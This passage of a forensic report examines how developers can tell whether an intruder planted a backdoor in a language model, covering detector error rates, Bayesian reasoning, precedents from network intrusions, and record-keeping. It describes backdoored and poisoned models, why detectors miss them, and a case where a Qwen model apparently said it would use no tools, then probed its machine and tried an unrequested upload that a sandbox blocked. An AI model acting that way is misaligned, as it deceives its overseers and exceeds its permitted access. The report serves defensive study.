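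Anyone buying a detector of this type should ask for its false-alarm rate on legitimate adapters. Every adapter is meant to change a model's behaviour, so the detector has to separate malicious changes from ordinary ones. Unlike the developer in the nine-day case, someone checking an adapter doesn't need a known-good copy to isolate the change, because the change comes in a separate file.

### Why the rates may not carry over

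Nobody can measure how often a test catches backdoors planted by real intruders, because researchers have very few models that they know real intruders altered. They use backdoors they planted themselves instead, and there are several reasons to expect tests to do worse on unknown ones.

Detectors do worse when a different research team tests them. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two recent rival detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own backdoored models and got lower detection rates than those published in the original papers. BAIT caught about 92% of the backdoors in one family of models and 43% in another. ICLScan caught none in one family, and it caught fixed-phrase backdoors only when given full knowledge of the hidden behaviour. These were fairly simple backdoors, planted by researchers who had no particular reason to defeat either tool.

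The same thing happened on a larger scale in TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran for several years from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says that a technique that worked on image recognition often failed on language and took significant work to adapt. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights worked best on small models when there were clean models to compare them with, and became much less effective on large ones. Working backwards to find the trigger was more successful but took far more computing. The report calls large language models an unsolved problem and traditional detection methods obsolete for them. That is probably too sweeping, since Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks later. But the largest model in the scanner's tests had 14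 billion weights, and frontier models are many times bigger.

Realistic triggers are also harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that depend on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They already knew what the backdoor did, which gave them an advantage. Their methods found the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

False-alarm rates may not carry over either. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. A model whose training images always show cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a backdoor. A test might then correctly find a trigger in a model that no intruder has touched, which would give the developer a safety problem to fix but no evidence of tampering.

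Real intruders may be easier to catch than these experiments suggest. Researchers have months to refine a backdoor, while an intruder may be in a hurry, know less about the model than its developer does, and settle for something crude. But the published detection rate could be far too high for an intruder who knows the company's own tests. A developer that quotes a published rate should treat it as an upper estimate unless it has good reason to think the intruder was unskilled.

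### Bayes' rule in the nine-day case

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should change an earlier estimate. It needs three numbers: the probability p that someone altered the model, judged before the test (the prior), the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. Then:

Probability of tampering after a clean result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Probability of tampering after an alarm = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

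Suppose, for illustration, that the developer puts the prior at 10%, and that its best test has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 1,000 developers in the same position, 100 would have a model that the intruder altered, and the test would flag 60 of these and miss 40. The other 900 would have a clean model, and the test would wrongly flag 45 and pass 855.

Of the 895 developers whose models pass, 40 have an altered model, so a pass lowers the probability of tampering from 10% to about 4.5%. That is a real improvement, but about one in 22 of these developers is still selling a tampered model. Of the 105 developers whose models fail, 60 have an altered model, so a fail raises the probability to about 57%. A fail is strong evidence of tampering, but there is still about a 43% chance that none occurred.

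If the backdoor is undetectable, the test flags altered and clean models at the same rate. If that rate is 5%, the test passes 95 of the 100 altered models and 855 of the 900 clean ones. Altered models are then 95 of the 950 that pass, or 10%, the same share as before the test. A test can be this uninformative even when no theorem shows that the backdoor is undetectable. In Lamerton and Roger's study, the fixed prompts flagged no models, altered or clean, when the auditors didn't know the politician, so on those figures a clean audit would also leave the estimate at 10%.

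A real developer doesn't know which kind of backdoor it might be facing. Suppose half of the intruders who would alter the model would use a backdoor the test catches 60% of the time, and the other half would use one it catches only by accident. The overall detection rate falls to 32.5%, and a clean result lowers the probability of tampering only to about 7.3%. About 70% of that remaining probability comes from backdoors the test cannot reliably catch, so repeating the test would achieve little.

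The same problem limits how much a developer can learn from running several different tests. If a second test had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, two clean results would lower the probability from 10% to about 1.9%. If it missed the same backdoors and cleared the same clean models, the probability would stay at 4.5%, where the first clean result left it. Five black-box techniques that all depend on the backdoor showing in the model's outputs are probably closer to one test than to five. A developer would usually learn more by adding a different kind of test, such as one that uses the weights.

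The prior also has a very large effect:

| Probability before the test | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.004% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 50% | 30% | 92% |

(Detection rate 60%, false-alarm rate 5%.)

Two developers could therefore get the same clean result from the same test and reasonably reach different conclusions. A developer that believes a skilled group gained access specifically to alter the model might put the chance of tampering at 50% before the test and still put it at 30% afterwards. A report that tests found nothing is of little use to a regulator unless it also gives the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the developer's estimate before testing.

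### Screening large numbers of models

The top row of the table describes a public site that scans every model it hosts, with no reason to suspect any particular one. Out of a million models, 100 have a backdoor. The test catches 60 of these but also flags 49,995 clean models. About one alarm in 830 is genuine, so a rule requiring every alarm to be reported would overwhelm the regulator with false reports.

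In their work on training data, Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 random conversations from each of three training sets for how concerning they were. Where 12.5% of the set was poisoned, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five conversations with that rating were poisoned, and at about 3%, one of three was. The model raised two false alarms each time, so its alarms became less reliable because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. The numbers are tiny, but Lamerton and Roger point out that even one flagged conversation would be enough to start an investigation, which is a sensible way to use such an alarm.

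Testing flagged models again can help. If the tests were independent and of the same quality, a second alarm would raise the probability of tampering from 0.12% to about 1.4%, and a third would raise it to about 15%. But a natural trojan might well set off all three. Reducing false alarms helps more. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, a single alarm would put the probability of tampering at about 37%. The Microsoft team had 13 clean models, but a researcher would have to test about 30,000 without a false alarm to be reasonably confident of a rate that low.

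The developer in the nine-day case does not face this many false alarms, because it is testing one model for a specific reason. An alarm from the same test has a 57% chance of being correct for that developer and a 0.12% chance for the public site. The difference comes entirely from what the developer knows about the break-in.

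## What long-hidden intrusions and firmware implants have taught investigators

Developers learn most of what they know about a break-in from investigators, who have long experience with intruders who hide well. The closest precedents for the nine-day case are intrusions into ordinary networks where the intruder stayed for months or hid in a part of a machine that its owner could not easily inspect. Five such cases became public between 2020 and 2025. None involved an AI model, but in each case the victims had to act before anyone knew exactly what had happened, and some never found out.

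### How investigators reconstruct an intrusion

An advanced persistent threat is an intruder with the skill, money and patience to get into a chosen organisation and stay there. Most known groups appear to work for governments. They usually want information or a way into other organisations, so they do best when nobody notices them. A criminal who locks files for ransom, by contrast, has to announce the break-in to get paid.

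Investigators rarely see such an intruder at work, so they reconstruct what happened afterwards, mostly from records that the victim kept for other reasons. Logs are usually the main source, because many systems write a line whenever someone signs in or changes a setting. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a few lines from one server's log, in which an administrator account copies a machine named DC01 and deletes the copy 28 minutes later. Administrators copy machines for good reasons too, so investigators next ask whether anyone at the organisation meant to make the copy.

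Network records show which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. They are most useful for machines with predictable traffic. A firewall or similar appliance should contact the internet only to fetch updates and send crash reports to its maker, so Yoder and colleagues regard any other outgoing connection from its management address as very suspicious.

A machine's working memory holds the programs it is running, including any that nobody ever saved to disk. The contents disappear when the power goes off, so investigators ask victims not to switch off a suspect machine. Backups are also useful because they preserve what was on the disk weeks or months earlier. In several cases that Yoder and colleagues describe, the intruders had already removed their software from the victim's systems, and investigators found it only in old backups.

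No single record is enough, so investigators compare the times across all the records, which they can do only while those records exist. A sign-in on one machine can explain a connection to another, and an entry that an intruder deleted in one place may survive somewhere else.

### When the intruder outlasts the logs

BRICKSTORM is an implant, a program that an intruder leaves behind to get back in. The security industry also calls it a backdoor, although it is ordinary software, not something a model has learned. From March 2025, investigators at Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found it at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies. Yoder and colleagues, of Mandiant and Google's threat intelligence group, attribute the campaign to groups they suspect of links to China. By December the campaign had affected dozens of organisations and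 had been running for at least three years, according to CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware*.

The intruders' average dwell time, or time inside before being found, was 393 days. In many cases that was longer than the victim kept its logs, so Mandiant often could not determine how the intruders had got in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes 90 days as the standard retention period. An organisation that keeps logs for 90 days and discovers an intrusion on day 393 has no logs from the first 303 days, including the initial entry.

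Even a victim with better records had gaps in them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) investigated an organisation that intruders had access to from April 2024 until at least September 3, 2025. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), published jointly with the US National Security Agency and Canada's cyber centre, traces the intruders' movements on April 11 and 12, 2024 almost step by step. On the first day they went from a web server to a machine holding an account database, and on the second from the same web server into the internal network. But the investigators could not tell how the intruders had first reached the web server, when they had planted the software that let them control it, or where they got the credentials for one of the accounts they used. The stolen data included cryptographic keys from a server that confirms users' identities.

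CISA and its partners published detection rules for BRICKSTORM and asked organisations to search for it using those rules. Anyone who found it, similar malware or "potentially related activity" was to report it immediately. This threshold is low enough that an organisation with only a suspicious connection and no malware sample would meet it.

Investigators may need to search more than once, because a few quiet weeks do not show that intruders have left. At one organisation, the intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the victim had begun its investigation, and set it to stay inactive until a date months later. Yoder and colleagues conclude that the intruders were watching the response.

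BRICKSTORM is an extreme case. Mandiant puts the median dwell time across its 2025 investigations at 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and 90 days of logs are plenty for an intrusion of that length. The BRICKSTORM figure is an average rather than a median, but that difference alone can't explain so large a gap. A retailer worried about ordinary criminals may reasonably decide that keeping logs longer isn't worth the expense.

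A developer of frontier models has more reason to plan for intrusions that stay hidden for a long time. The BRICKSTORM intruders were particularly interested in technology companies, where they read the email of developers and system administrators and downloaded private code. On average, they went undetected for much longer than the eight months that pass before discovery in the nine-day case. Published dwell times may also be too low, because they can't include intrusions that nobody has found.

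### A valid signature on an altered program

In 2020, intruders got into the system that SolarWinds, an American company, used to turn source code into its finished Orion software, which monitors computer networks. They added their own code during that step. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a routine update between March and June. Keeping every log would not have helped those customers, because the code was added before the software reached them.

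A digital signature shows that a file came from whoever holds the signing key and that nobody has changed it since. Both were true of the altered updates. But the attackers had changed the program before SolarWinds signed it, so the signature could not show that it was the program the company meant to sign.

FireEye, a security firm that used Orion, discovered the tampering after noticing that someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to confirm sign-ins to an employee's account. While investigating its own break-in, it traced the intruders to the Orion update, and it published the finding on December 13, 2020. By then the altered software had been in circulation for almost nine months.

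Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers had installed an affected update. US officials later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had entered, fewer than one in 100 of those exposed. The intruders apparently chose not to pursue the rest. SolarWinds never publicly established how the intruders first got into its network, and the US securities regulator later sued the company over what it had told investors.

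On the day of FireEye's announcement, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion. Agencies had to assume, even without evidence, that every machine Orion monitored was compromised and that the intruders had set up other ways back in. CISA also told agencies with the necessary expertise to copy the machines' memory and disks before changing anything.

Like the SolarWinds signature, the hash in the nine-day case was made too late. Signing the checkpoint as well would add nothing, because a signature made after the change protects the changed version.

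### Why a machine cannot vouch for itself

Customers could at least remove Orion, since it was a program running on an operating system they still controlled. Firmware is harder to deal with because this built-in software includes the first instructions a machine runs when it is switched on. Those instructions load a second program, which loads the operating system, which runs everything else, including any security tools.

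Security tools depend on the operating system, which in turn depends on the firmware. A security tool reads files through the operating system, so an intruder who controls the operating system may show the tool a clean copy of a file while the machine runs a different one. A better tool on the same machine has the same problem. The operating system cannot reliably check the firmware either, because the firmware runs first and sets up the conditions in which the operating system works.

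Engineers deal with this by starting from something an intruder cannot change, called a root of trust. In Secure Boot, fixed code in the hardware checks the signature of the next stage of startup before running it, and that stage checks the one after. Investigators without a root of trust can examine the evidence elsewhere, for instance by copying a machine's memory to a computer the intruder never touched.

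In December 2023, the security firm Volexity noticed an intruder moving around a customer's network and traced the activity to two previously unknown flaws in Ivanti gateways, which employees use to connect to their employer's network from outside. Ivanti had an integrity checker, a tool that compares the files on a gateway with the ones that should be there. TechTarget reports that Ivanti released a separate, external checker in January 2024 after attackers manipulated the one built into the gateways.

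The external checker also missed intrusions. CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure* (2024), written with the FBI and agencies in four other countries, reports that investigators found malicious files on gateways where neither checker had found a mismatch. Some intruders had also removed traces of their activity, which left the gateway looking untouched. CISA concluded that a clean scan was not a reliable sign that there had been no earlier intrusion, and that it could create "a false sense of security".

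CISA also showed in its own laboratory that an intruder might keep full control of a gateway even after the owner reset it to factory settings. Ivanti disagreed about how much this mattered. According to SC Media's *CISA warns of root persistence in hacked Ivanti devices*, Ivanti had by then updated the external checker and said that a remote attacker who tried this on a real gateway would lose the connection. Ivanti may be right, and CISA had shown only that the attack was possible. But a gateway's owner had no good way to find out which of them was right about that device. Because Ivanti restricts access to the inside of its gateways and may encrypt their contents, CISA warned that investigators might recover little from some versions and recommended examining the machines around them instead.

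CISA therefore told owners to assume that intruders had every password stored on an affected gateway, and that a skilled intruder could survive a reset and lie dormant for any length of time. It asked them to consider whether to keep using the gateways. It still recommended running Ivanti's latest checker. A mismatch would be worth knowing about, though finding none proved little.

According to CISA's advice to buyers, if the software on a device can modify the tool that checks it, the owner cannot establish a root of trust without sending the device back to its manufacturer.

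### Orders to preserve evidence before anyone is sure

By September 2025, CISA was dealing with intruders who had exploited previously unknown flaws in Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA) firewalls. They had altered the read-only memory, which holds the code that starts the device before the operating system loads. Despite the memory's name, someone with enough access can rewrite it on these models. The change survived restarts and software upgrades. Cisco believed the group had been able to alter the memory this way since at least 2024.

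CISA's *ED 25-03*, an emergency directive of September 25, 2025, gave civilian federal agencies until the end of the next day to copy the memory of every internet-facing ASA hardware firewall and send CISA the copies. CISA would analyze them on its own systems, so the result did not depend on the suspect firewall. If CISA found a compromise, the affected agency had to disconnect the firewall without switching it off and report the incident.

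All agencies also had to send CISA a full inventory of the affected products by October 2, even if their analysis found no sign of an intruder. In the terms of the nine-day case, this is a duty to report exposure, meaning ownership of equipment that an intruder could have entered. The statute behind such directives allows this requirement because it covers threats that are "known or reasonably suspected".

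Under the directive, CISA required less of agencies with Cisco's newer Firepower line. It noted that Firepower's Secure Boot would detect the altered read-only memory, and it required only updates for devices running the Firepower Threat Defense software. TripleHelix (2025), in *ED 25-03 Guidance for Device Updates and Patching November 12, 2025*, reposted a notice in which CISA said some devices agencies had reported as patched were running versions that were still vulnerable.

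In April 2026, CISA (2026) and its British counterpart announced that they had found FIRESTARTER, an implant that can survive both updates and restarts, on a federal agency's Firepower device running ASA software. The 2025 directive had told agencies to count devices of that type but had not named them among those whose memory they had to submit. According to CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls*, the implant stayed in place when the agency installed the September patches, and the intruders used it to return in March 2026. Cisco located it in the base operating system underneath the firewall software, outside the read-only memory that Secure Boot may well have protected as intended.

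CISA discovered FIRESTARTER because its monitoring picked up suspicious connections from the device. It determined that the intruders had installed the implant before September 25, 2025, but not the exact day. CISA's public notice states as fact that the intruders got in through one or both of the known flaws, but TechNadu's *Attackers Breach US Agency via Cisco Firepower and Secure Firewall Devices* reports that CISA "assesses, but has not confirmed" how they got in.

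Cisco's test for the implant could produce both false negatives and false positives. It looks for a running program with a particular name, and Cisco warned from the start that the name might change, in which case the test would miss the implant. A week later, Cisco added that a harmless program of the same name sometimes got stuck and produced the same result on a clean device. The advisory explains how to tell the two programs apart but doesn't estimate how often either error occurs.

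The authorities also gave different instructions about cutting the power. Doing so removes FIRESTARTER but also wipes the memory that investigators would want to examine. CISA told organisations not to unplug a device unless the agency asked them to, according to The Record's *CISA*, a news report from the same day. FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, told cloud providers to unplug every affected device within six days, even if they had found no sign of compromise.

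Each instruction made sense for its purpose. CISA was still investigating and needed evidence, while FedRAMP wanted to protect government data and didn't trust a clean result enough to leave a device running. But FedRAMP only recommended collecting logs first, and it made sending in a copy of the memory optional. A provider that took only the mandatory steps would have had a safer device but might never have been able to learn whether the implant had been on it.

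Owners again had to make broad assumptions about what was compromised. CISA said agencies could still have an intruder on their devices after installing every required update. Cisco advised owners who had confirmed a compromise to treat the device's entire configuration as untrusted, including its passwords, certificates and keys.

### Half a second too slow

The best-known discovery of recent years, hidden code in XZ Utils, was made without a monitoring programme. XZ Utils is a free compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. Two releases in early 2024 contained the code, which would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many of the world's servers. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years doing useful work on the project and had gained the authority to publish releases.

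Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, was measuring a database's performance when he noticed that logging in to his test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He investigated, found the hidden code and published a warning on March 29, 2024. By then the two releases had reached mainly test versions of Linux. Without his warning, they would probably have been on a very large number of working servers a few months later.

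Freund needed great skill to trace the delay to its cause, but he just happened to be taking such precise measurements on an affected machine. The code was public, so anyone could have inspected it. Testing a server from outside would not have helped much, because the hidden code responded only to someone with the secret key. It resembled the cryptographers' black-box backdoors in this way, but someone who could read the program could detect it, and Freund confirmed his suspicion by doing so.

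Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or several. Nobody is known to have used the code to break into a server, but someone may have done so undetected. CISA advised users to return to an earlier version, look for malicious activity and report anything they found.

Choosing an earlier version to return to was difficult because Jia Tan had also worked on releases from before the hidden code appeared. Some Linux developers argued for going back to a version that predated all of Jia Tan's contributions. A known-good copy has to predate the intruder's access, which may have begun long before the first known change. The affected releases were also hard to get rid of. In August 2025 the security firm Binarly reported that a public library of ready-made software packages still offered some that contained them.

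### Where the comparison with models holds

Asking a model whether it has a hidden loyalty has much the same weakness as running an integrity checker on the device it is supposed to check, because the answer comes from the thing under suspicion. Lamerton and Roger's direct questions revealed nothing unless the auditor already knew the beneficiary, as CISA's experience with Ivanti would suggest. The reasons are different, since a model may give a false answer without any intruder interfering with the test.

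The lesson also applies to the machines around the model. If the intruder still controls the server where a developer computes the model's file hashes, that server can report the expected value for an altered file. The developer should copy the file to a machine that the intruder could not have reached and compute the hash there.

A model is easier to examine than firmware in this respect, because its weights do nothing until a program loads them. An altered model cannot interfere with a separate program that reads its file, unless the file format allows hidden code to run when the file is opened. Investigators need no special equipment to reach the weights. They also don't face the choice between safety and evidence that divided CISA and FedRAMP, because a developer can stop using a checkpoint and still keep an exact copy for later study.

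Investigators can read the file that holds a large model's weights, but nobody can yet work out from the weights what the model does. This is easier with conventional code. CISA analysed 11 samples of the BRICKSTORM malware and explained, function by function, what each could do. An expert with enough time can usually work out what a piece of firmware does, because people wrote it as a series of instructions.

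### Where the comparison fails

Investigators can often check firmware without understanding it, because the maker has the original to compare it with. Cisco knows exactly what code each type of firewall should have, and thousands of identical devices are supposed to carry it. A single difference in that code is enough to show that something is wrong. Whether a developer can check a model this way depends on when the tampering took place.

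| | Firmware | Model altered after training | Model altered during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an original to compare with? | Yes, the maker has it | Yes, if someone saved the finished weights beforehand | Perhaps only an earlier, unfinished checkpoint |
| Can investigators read all of it? | Sometimes only with the maker's help | Yes | Yes |
| What does a difference show? | That something changed the code | That something changed the weights | Very little, since training changes the weights anyway |
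| Can an expert tell what the change does? | Usually, with time | Rarely | Rarely |

The comparison with firmware is quite good for a finished model. If a company has released the weights publicly, many people have copies, and an intruder who altered the company's copy could not alter all of theirs. The comparison fails if the intruder altered the model partway through training, because no version of the finished weights exists without the intruder's influence.

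The SolarWinds attack is a closer parallel than firmware implants, because the intruders altered the product while the company was building it. But SolarWinds had its programmers' source code, which the intruders had left clean, so it could rebuild the program on a trusted machine and compare the result with what customers had received. The equivalent for a model would be to repeat the training from the last trusted checkpoint. For a frontier model, that could take months and cost a great deal, and it would not normally produce the same weights. Thousands of processors working in parallel add up numbers in slightly different orders, and the small differences grow as training goes on.

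Developers can make training repeatable, though it then runs somewhat slower. An exact repeat would expose an intruder who had written directly to a checkpoint, because the new weights would not match the old ones. But if the intruder had altered the training data, the repeat would produce the same altered model, and the developer could easily mistake the match for evidence that nobody had tampered with it.

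The comparison also fails because a model with a backdoor would mostly lack the clues that exposed these implants, which makes it look harder to detect than any of the five cases. In most of them, the first clue was a side effect of what the intruders were doing. Volexity and CISA noticed unusual activity on a network, FireEye noticed an unfamiliar phone, and Freund noticed a delay. An implant generally has to communicate with its operator to be useful, and running extra code takes time. A model with a backdoor does not need to contact anyone, because the answers the backdoor triggers leave through the same channel as its normal ones. It also takes no more computing time than before, because the intruder has only changed the values of existing weights.

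Investigators can still look for traces of the intrusion itself. Whoever altered the model had to sign in, move between machines, and either write a very large file or change the data and programs that produced the model. These steps leave the same kinds of traces as the BRICKSTORM intrusions did, and the traces disappear on the same schedule. A BRICKSTORM victim that had lost its logs could still find the implant on a disk or in a backup and learn a good deal from it. The developer in the nine-day case has also lost its logs, but its copy of the model may not reveal anything.

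## What can be examined when the model itself gives no answer

A developer keeps many records while building and selling a model, often for reasons unrelated to security, and some may outlast the access logs. Different kinds of records help with different questions, and most are useful only if they were made before or during the intrusion.

| Record | Question it can answer | When someone must have made it | How it fails |
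|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Which account opened or changed a file, and when? | During the intrusion | They expire, and an intruder with enough access can delete them |
| Hashes and signatures | Is this the same file as before? | Before the intrusion | A hash taken afterwards matches the altered file |
| Stored checkpoints | What were the weights at an earlier point? | Before the intrusion | Developers delete them to save space, or keep them where the intruder can reach them |
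| Data records | What did the model learn from, and where did it come from? | When the data arrived | An accurate record of a poisoned source looks normal |
| Approvals | Did anyone authorise this change? | At the time of the change | A dishonest employee or a stolen account can approve it |
| Records of use | What did the model do for its users? | While people were using it | Contracts or privacy rules may prevent the developer from keeping them |

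Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logging. A common method includes in each log entry a hash of the previous entry, so that removing or editing an entry breaks the chain. The break shows that the log was changed but doesn't restore the original, so the developer also needs a second copy on a system with different administrators. Even a complete log identifies an account rather than a person, so an intruder using a stolen password looks like the employee it belongs to.

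They also want auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. Reading the data is a poor substitute. If 250 of a billion training documents are malicious, someone who reads a random million of them has only about a 22% chance of seeing one, and might not recognise it. With good records, a developer who later learns that a data supplier had an intruder can look up which models were trained on that supplier's files.

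Approvals are most useful when combined with logs. A checkpoint that changed on a day when nobody had approved a change is a specific sign of tampering, which the developer in the nine-day case lacks. But Banerjee and Aarne count insiders among the main threats, and an insider may be the person who gives the approvals. Requiring two people to approve each change helps with this.

Usage records are the only records that could show a backdoor in operation. If investigators later learn the trigger from another source, perhaps a seized computer, they can search old conversations for it and work out which customers the backdoor affected.

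### Comparing a served model with a signed reference

The strongest check available for a finished model is to compare the copy customers use with a reference someone signed earlier. This comparison takes several steps, and investigators can make mistakes at each one.

1. Find a reference from before the exposure. Someone must have computed the hash before the first day of unauthorised access and signed it with a key that the intruder couldn't use.
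2. Verify the signature and, separately, the date. A signature shows who signed the hash but not when, because the signer can enter any date. Investigators need a timestamp from an outside service, or a copy of the hash that someone outside the company received at the time.
3. Copy the model from the machines that answer customers. A large service runs many copies, and the one in the archive may be clean when one in use is not.
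4. Compute the hash of each copy on a computer that the intruder could not have reached, and compare it with the reference.
5. Look for an innocent explanation if they differ. Developers often round the weights so that a model runs faster, or split the file between processors, and either step changes the hash. Investigators can repeat the conversion on the reference file with trusted software and compare the results.
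6. Check whatever else the service loads, including add-on weights, standing instructions to the model and the software that runs it.
7. Restart the service from the checked files. A machine may still be running something it loaded earlier.

If the model file's hash matches that of the reference copy, every weight is the same. Adding a backdoor to the file would change its hash, however well the backdoor was hidden, because the chance that two different files share a modern hash is negligible. But the reference copy may itself contain a backdoor, as the signed SolarWinds updates did. A match today also doesn't show what the machines were running last month, unless they logged a hash each time they loaded the model.

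Customers who use a model over the internet can't take these steps themselves and have to rely on the developer, or on an auditor with access to the developer's machines.

### While the weights are still changing

During training there is no stable file to compare with, but hashes can still show whether anyone changed a checkpoint between saving and loading. The training program can compute a hash of each checkpoint when saving it, store the hash somewhere else, and check it whenever anyone loads the file. This can detect tampering by an intruder who could write to the checkpoints but not to the training program or the data.

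Investigators can also look at which checkpoints were loaded. A training run normally keeps its weights in memory and reads a checkpoint only when it restarts. An intruder who overwrites a saved file therefore changes the final model only if the developer later restarts from that file, builds a new version from it or releases it. Large runs often restart because of hardware failures, so a record of restarts may not rule out tampering, but it does reduce the number of files that investigators need to examine.

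Hashes of checkpoints miss an intruder who changed the weights in memory or altered the training program. Reproducible training could expose these changes. The developer fixes everything that affects the result, including the order of the data, the random numbers, the software versions and the order in which processors add up their results. Anyone with the same starting checkpoint can then repeat part of the run and should get exactly the same weights. With stored intermediate checkpoints, investigators can repeat only the suspicious period. They also need hashes of the data from before the intrusion, since repeating the run can't expose poisoned data.

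The costs differ enormously. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, and a checkpoint takes 14 bytes per weight once it includes what the program needs to resume training. One checkpoint is then 14 terabytes. At an assumed storage price of $20 per terabyte per month:

| Precaution | Size or computing needed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of every hourly checkpoint for 90 days | About 70 kilobytes | Almost nothing |
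| One full checkpoint a day for 90 days | 1,260 terabytes | $25,000 a month |
| Every hourly checkpoint for 90 days | About 30,000 terabytes | $600,000 a month |
| Repeating nine days of training on 50,000 processors, at $2 per processor-hour | 10.8 million processor-hours | $22 million |

Another drawback of reproducible training is that the developer has to accept slower training from the start, before there is any sign of an intruder. Some developers will reasonably decide against it, but not keeping the hashes is much harder to justify.

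### What governments ask companies to keep

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance uses "Super Intelligence" where most people would write "AI". According to Robinson's *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (2026), a presidential order of September 29 told federal agencies to make that change.

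The guidance mainly covers agents that act outside their instructions, rather than intruders who alter models, but much of it would help with both. One of its ten practices is "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence". Another is to validate and secure the monitoring systems, because the evidence may otherwise be unreliable. NIST, NSA and CISA also list "clean recovery baselines" among the established preparations for an incident. Such a baseline is a known-good copy, so a developer that keeps one for recovery can also use it as evidence.

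The agencies advise running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, partly to stop the agents from coordinating without permission. Wiping a machine after each task also erases any logs stored there, so a developer has to send the logs elsewhere first to keep them as evidence.

In a memo of December 3, 2026, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI systems did, and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around them. Robinson reports that the memo's sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies. Prosecutors should also ask whether it was reasonable to choose zero data retention, under which the company providing the model doesn't store prompts and answers.

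The memo creates no new legal duty and does not require any particular method of record-keeping. It matters only once a company is under investigation, but companies will presumably plan for that. A business may have good privacy reasons for not keeping its users' conversations, and it isn't yet clear how prosecutors will treat those reasons. Hashes, approvals and records of loaded checkpoints raise much less of a privacy problem, since they contain little or nothing about users.

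The European Union's AI Act has a binding rule on preserving evidence, though it applies to few cases of possible tampering. Under Article 73, a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate it without delay. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the AI system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, but it doesn't need their permission.

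The rule applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning companies that develop such systems, or have them developed, and put them on the market under their own name. A business that just uses such a system must report a serious incident to the provider, and takes on the Article 73 duties only if it can't reach the provider. The developer in the nine-day case would not have to report under this rule, because it knows of no serious incident and a general-purpose model is not automatically a high-risk system.

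It makes sense for the developer to keep an exact copy of the suspect model before training it further. More training might weaken a backdoor, and it would change the weights that investigators want to study. Storing the copy costs very little.

### Replaying the Qwen upload

Investigators used a record of a model's behaviour in this way in October 2026, when suspicion fell on the model's maker rather than an intruder. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, by the Canadian AI company Cohere, describes a test of one of the Qwen models that the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but it then looked through a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and tried to upload a short test string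 to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox, a closed test environment, blocked the upload.

Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that Cohere could not tell whether the attempted upload was a leftover from training or a deliberate way to contact Alibaba's servers. It happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) reports that outside researchers thought a training leftover more likely.

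Three days later the security firm Check Point published a replay in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). The firm gave the model the recorded text up to the point where it was about to write the destination, and had it complete the text 64 times. According to Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, the completions contained 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. No single destination can therefore have appeared in more than 13 replays, or about 20%. If someone had trained the model to send data to one fixed address in this situation, investigators would expect to see that address much more often.

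As Check Point acknowledges, the replay can't establish how often the model decides to upload something, because it starts after the model has begun the command. The replay also can't rule out a fixed destination in some other situation, or a planted tendency to upload data to whatever destination the model chooses. It doesn't show what anyone at Alibaba intended.

The percentages also depend heavily on where a replay starts. Constantin reports that in Cohere's own replays, the model wrote a web address in 4% of completions, but in 92% after Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk. Check Point found that swapping the order of two program names changed how often the model then wrote a network command. These figures help show what affects the behaviour, but they do not estimate how often a user would encounter it.

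To measure how often the upload happens, someone would have to start each run from the original request. If the true rate were one in 100,000, it would take about 300,000 fresh runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one upload. Cohere's one repeat without an upload is therefore almost no evidence that the problem has gone away.

Wes concludes that the evidence supports an unsafe attempt but does not prove a backdoor, and that companies should not give the model broad freedom to act on its own without further investigation. That seems right, because one unexplained upload attempt is enough reason to restrict what a model may do, but accusing its maker of planting a backdoor requires much better evidence.

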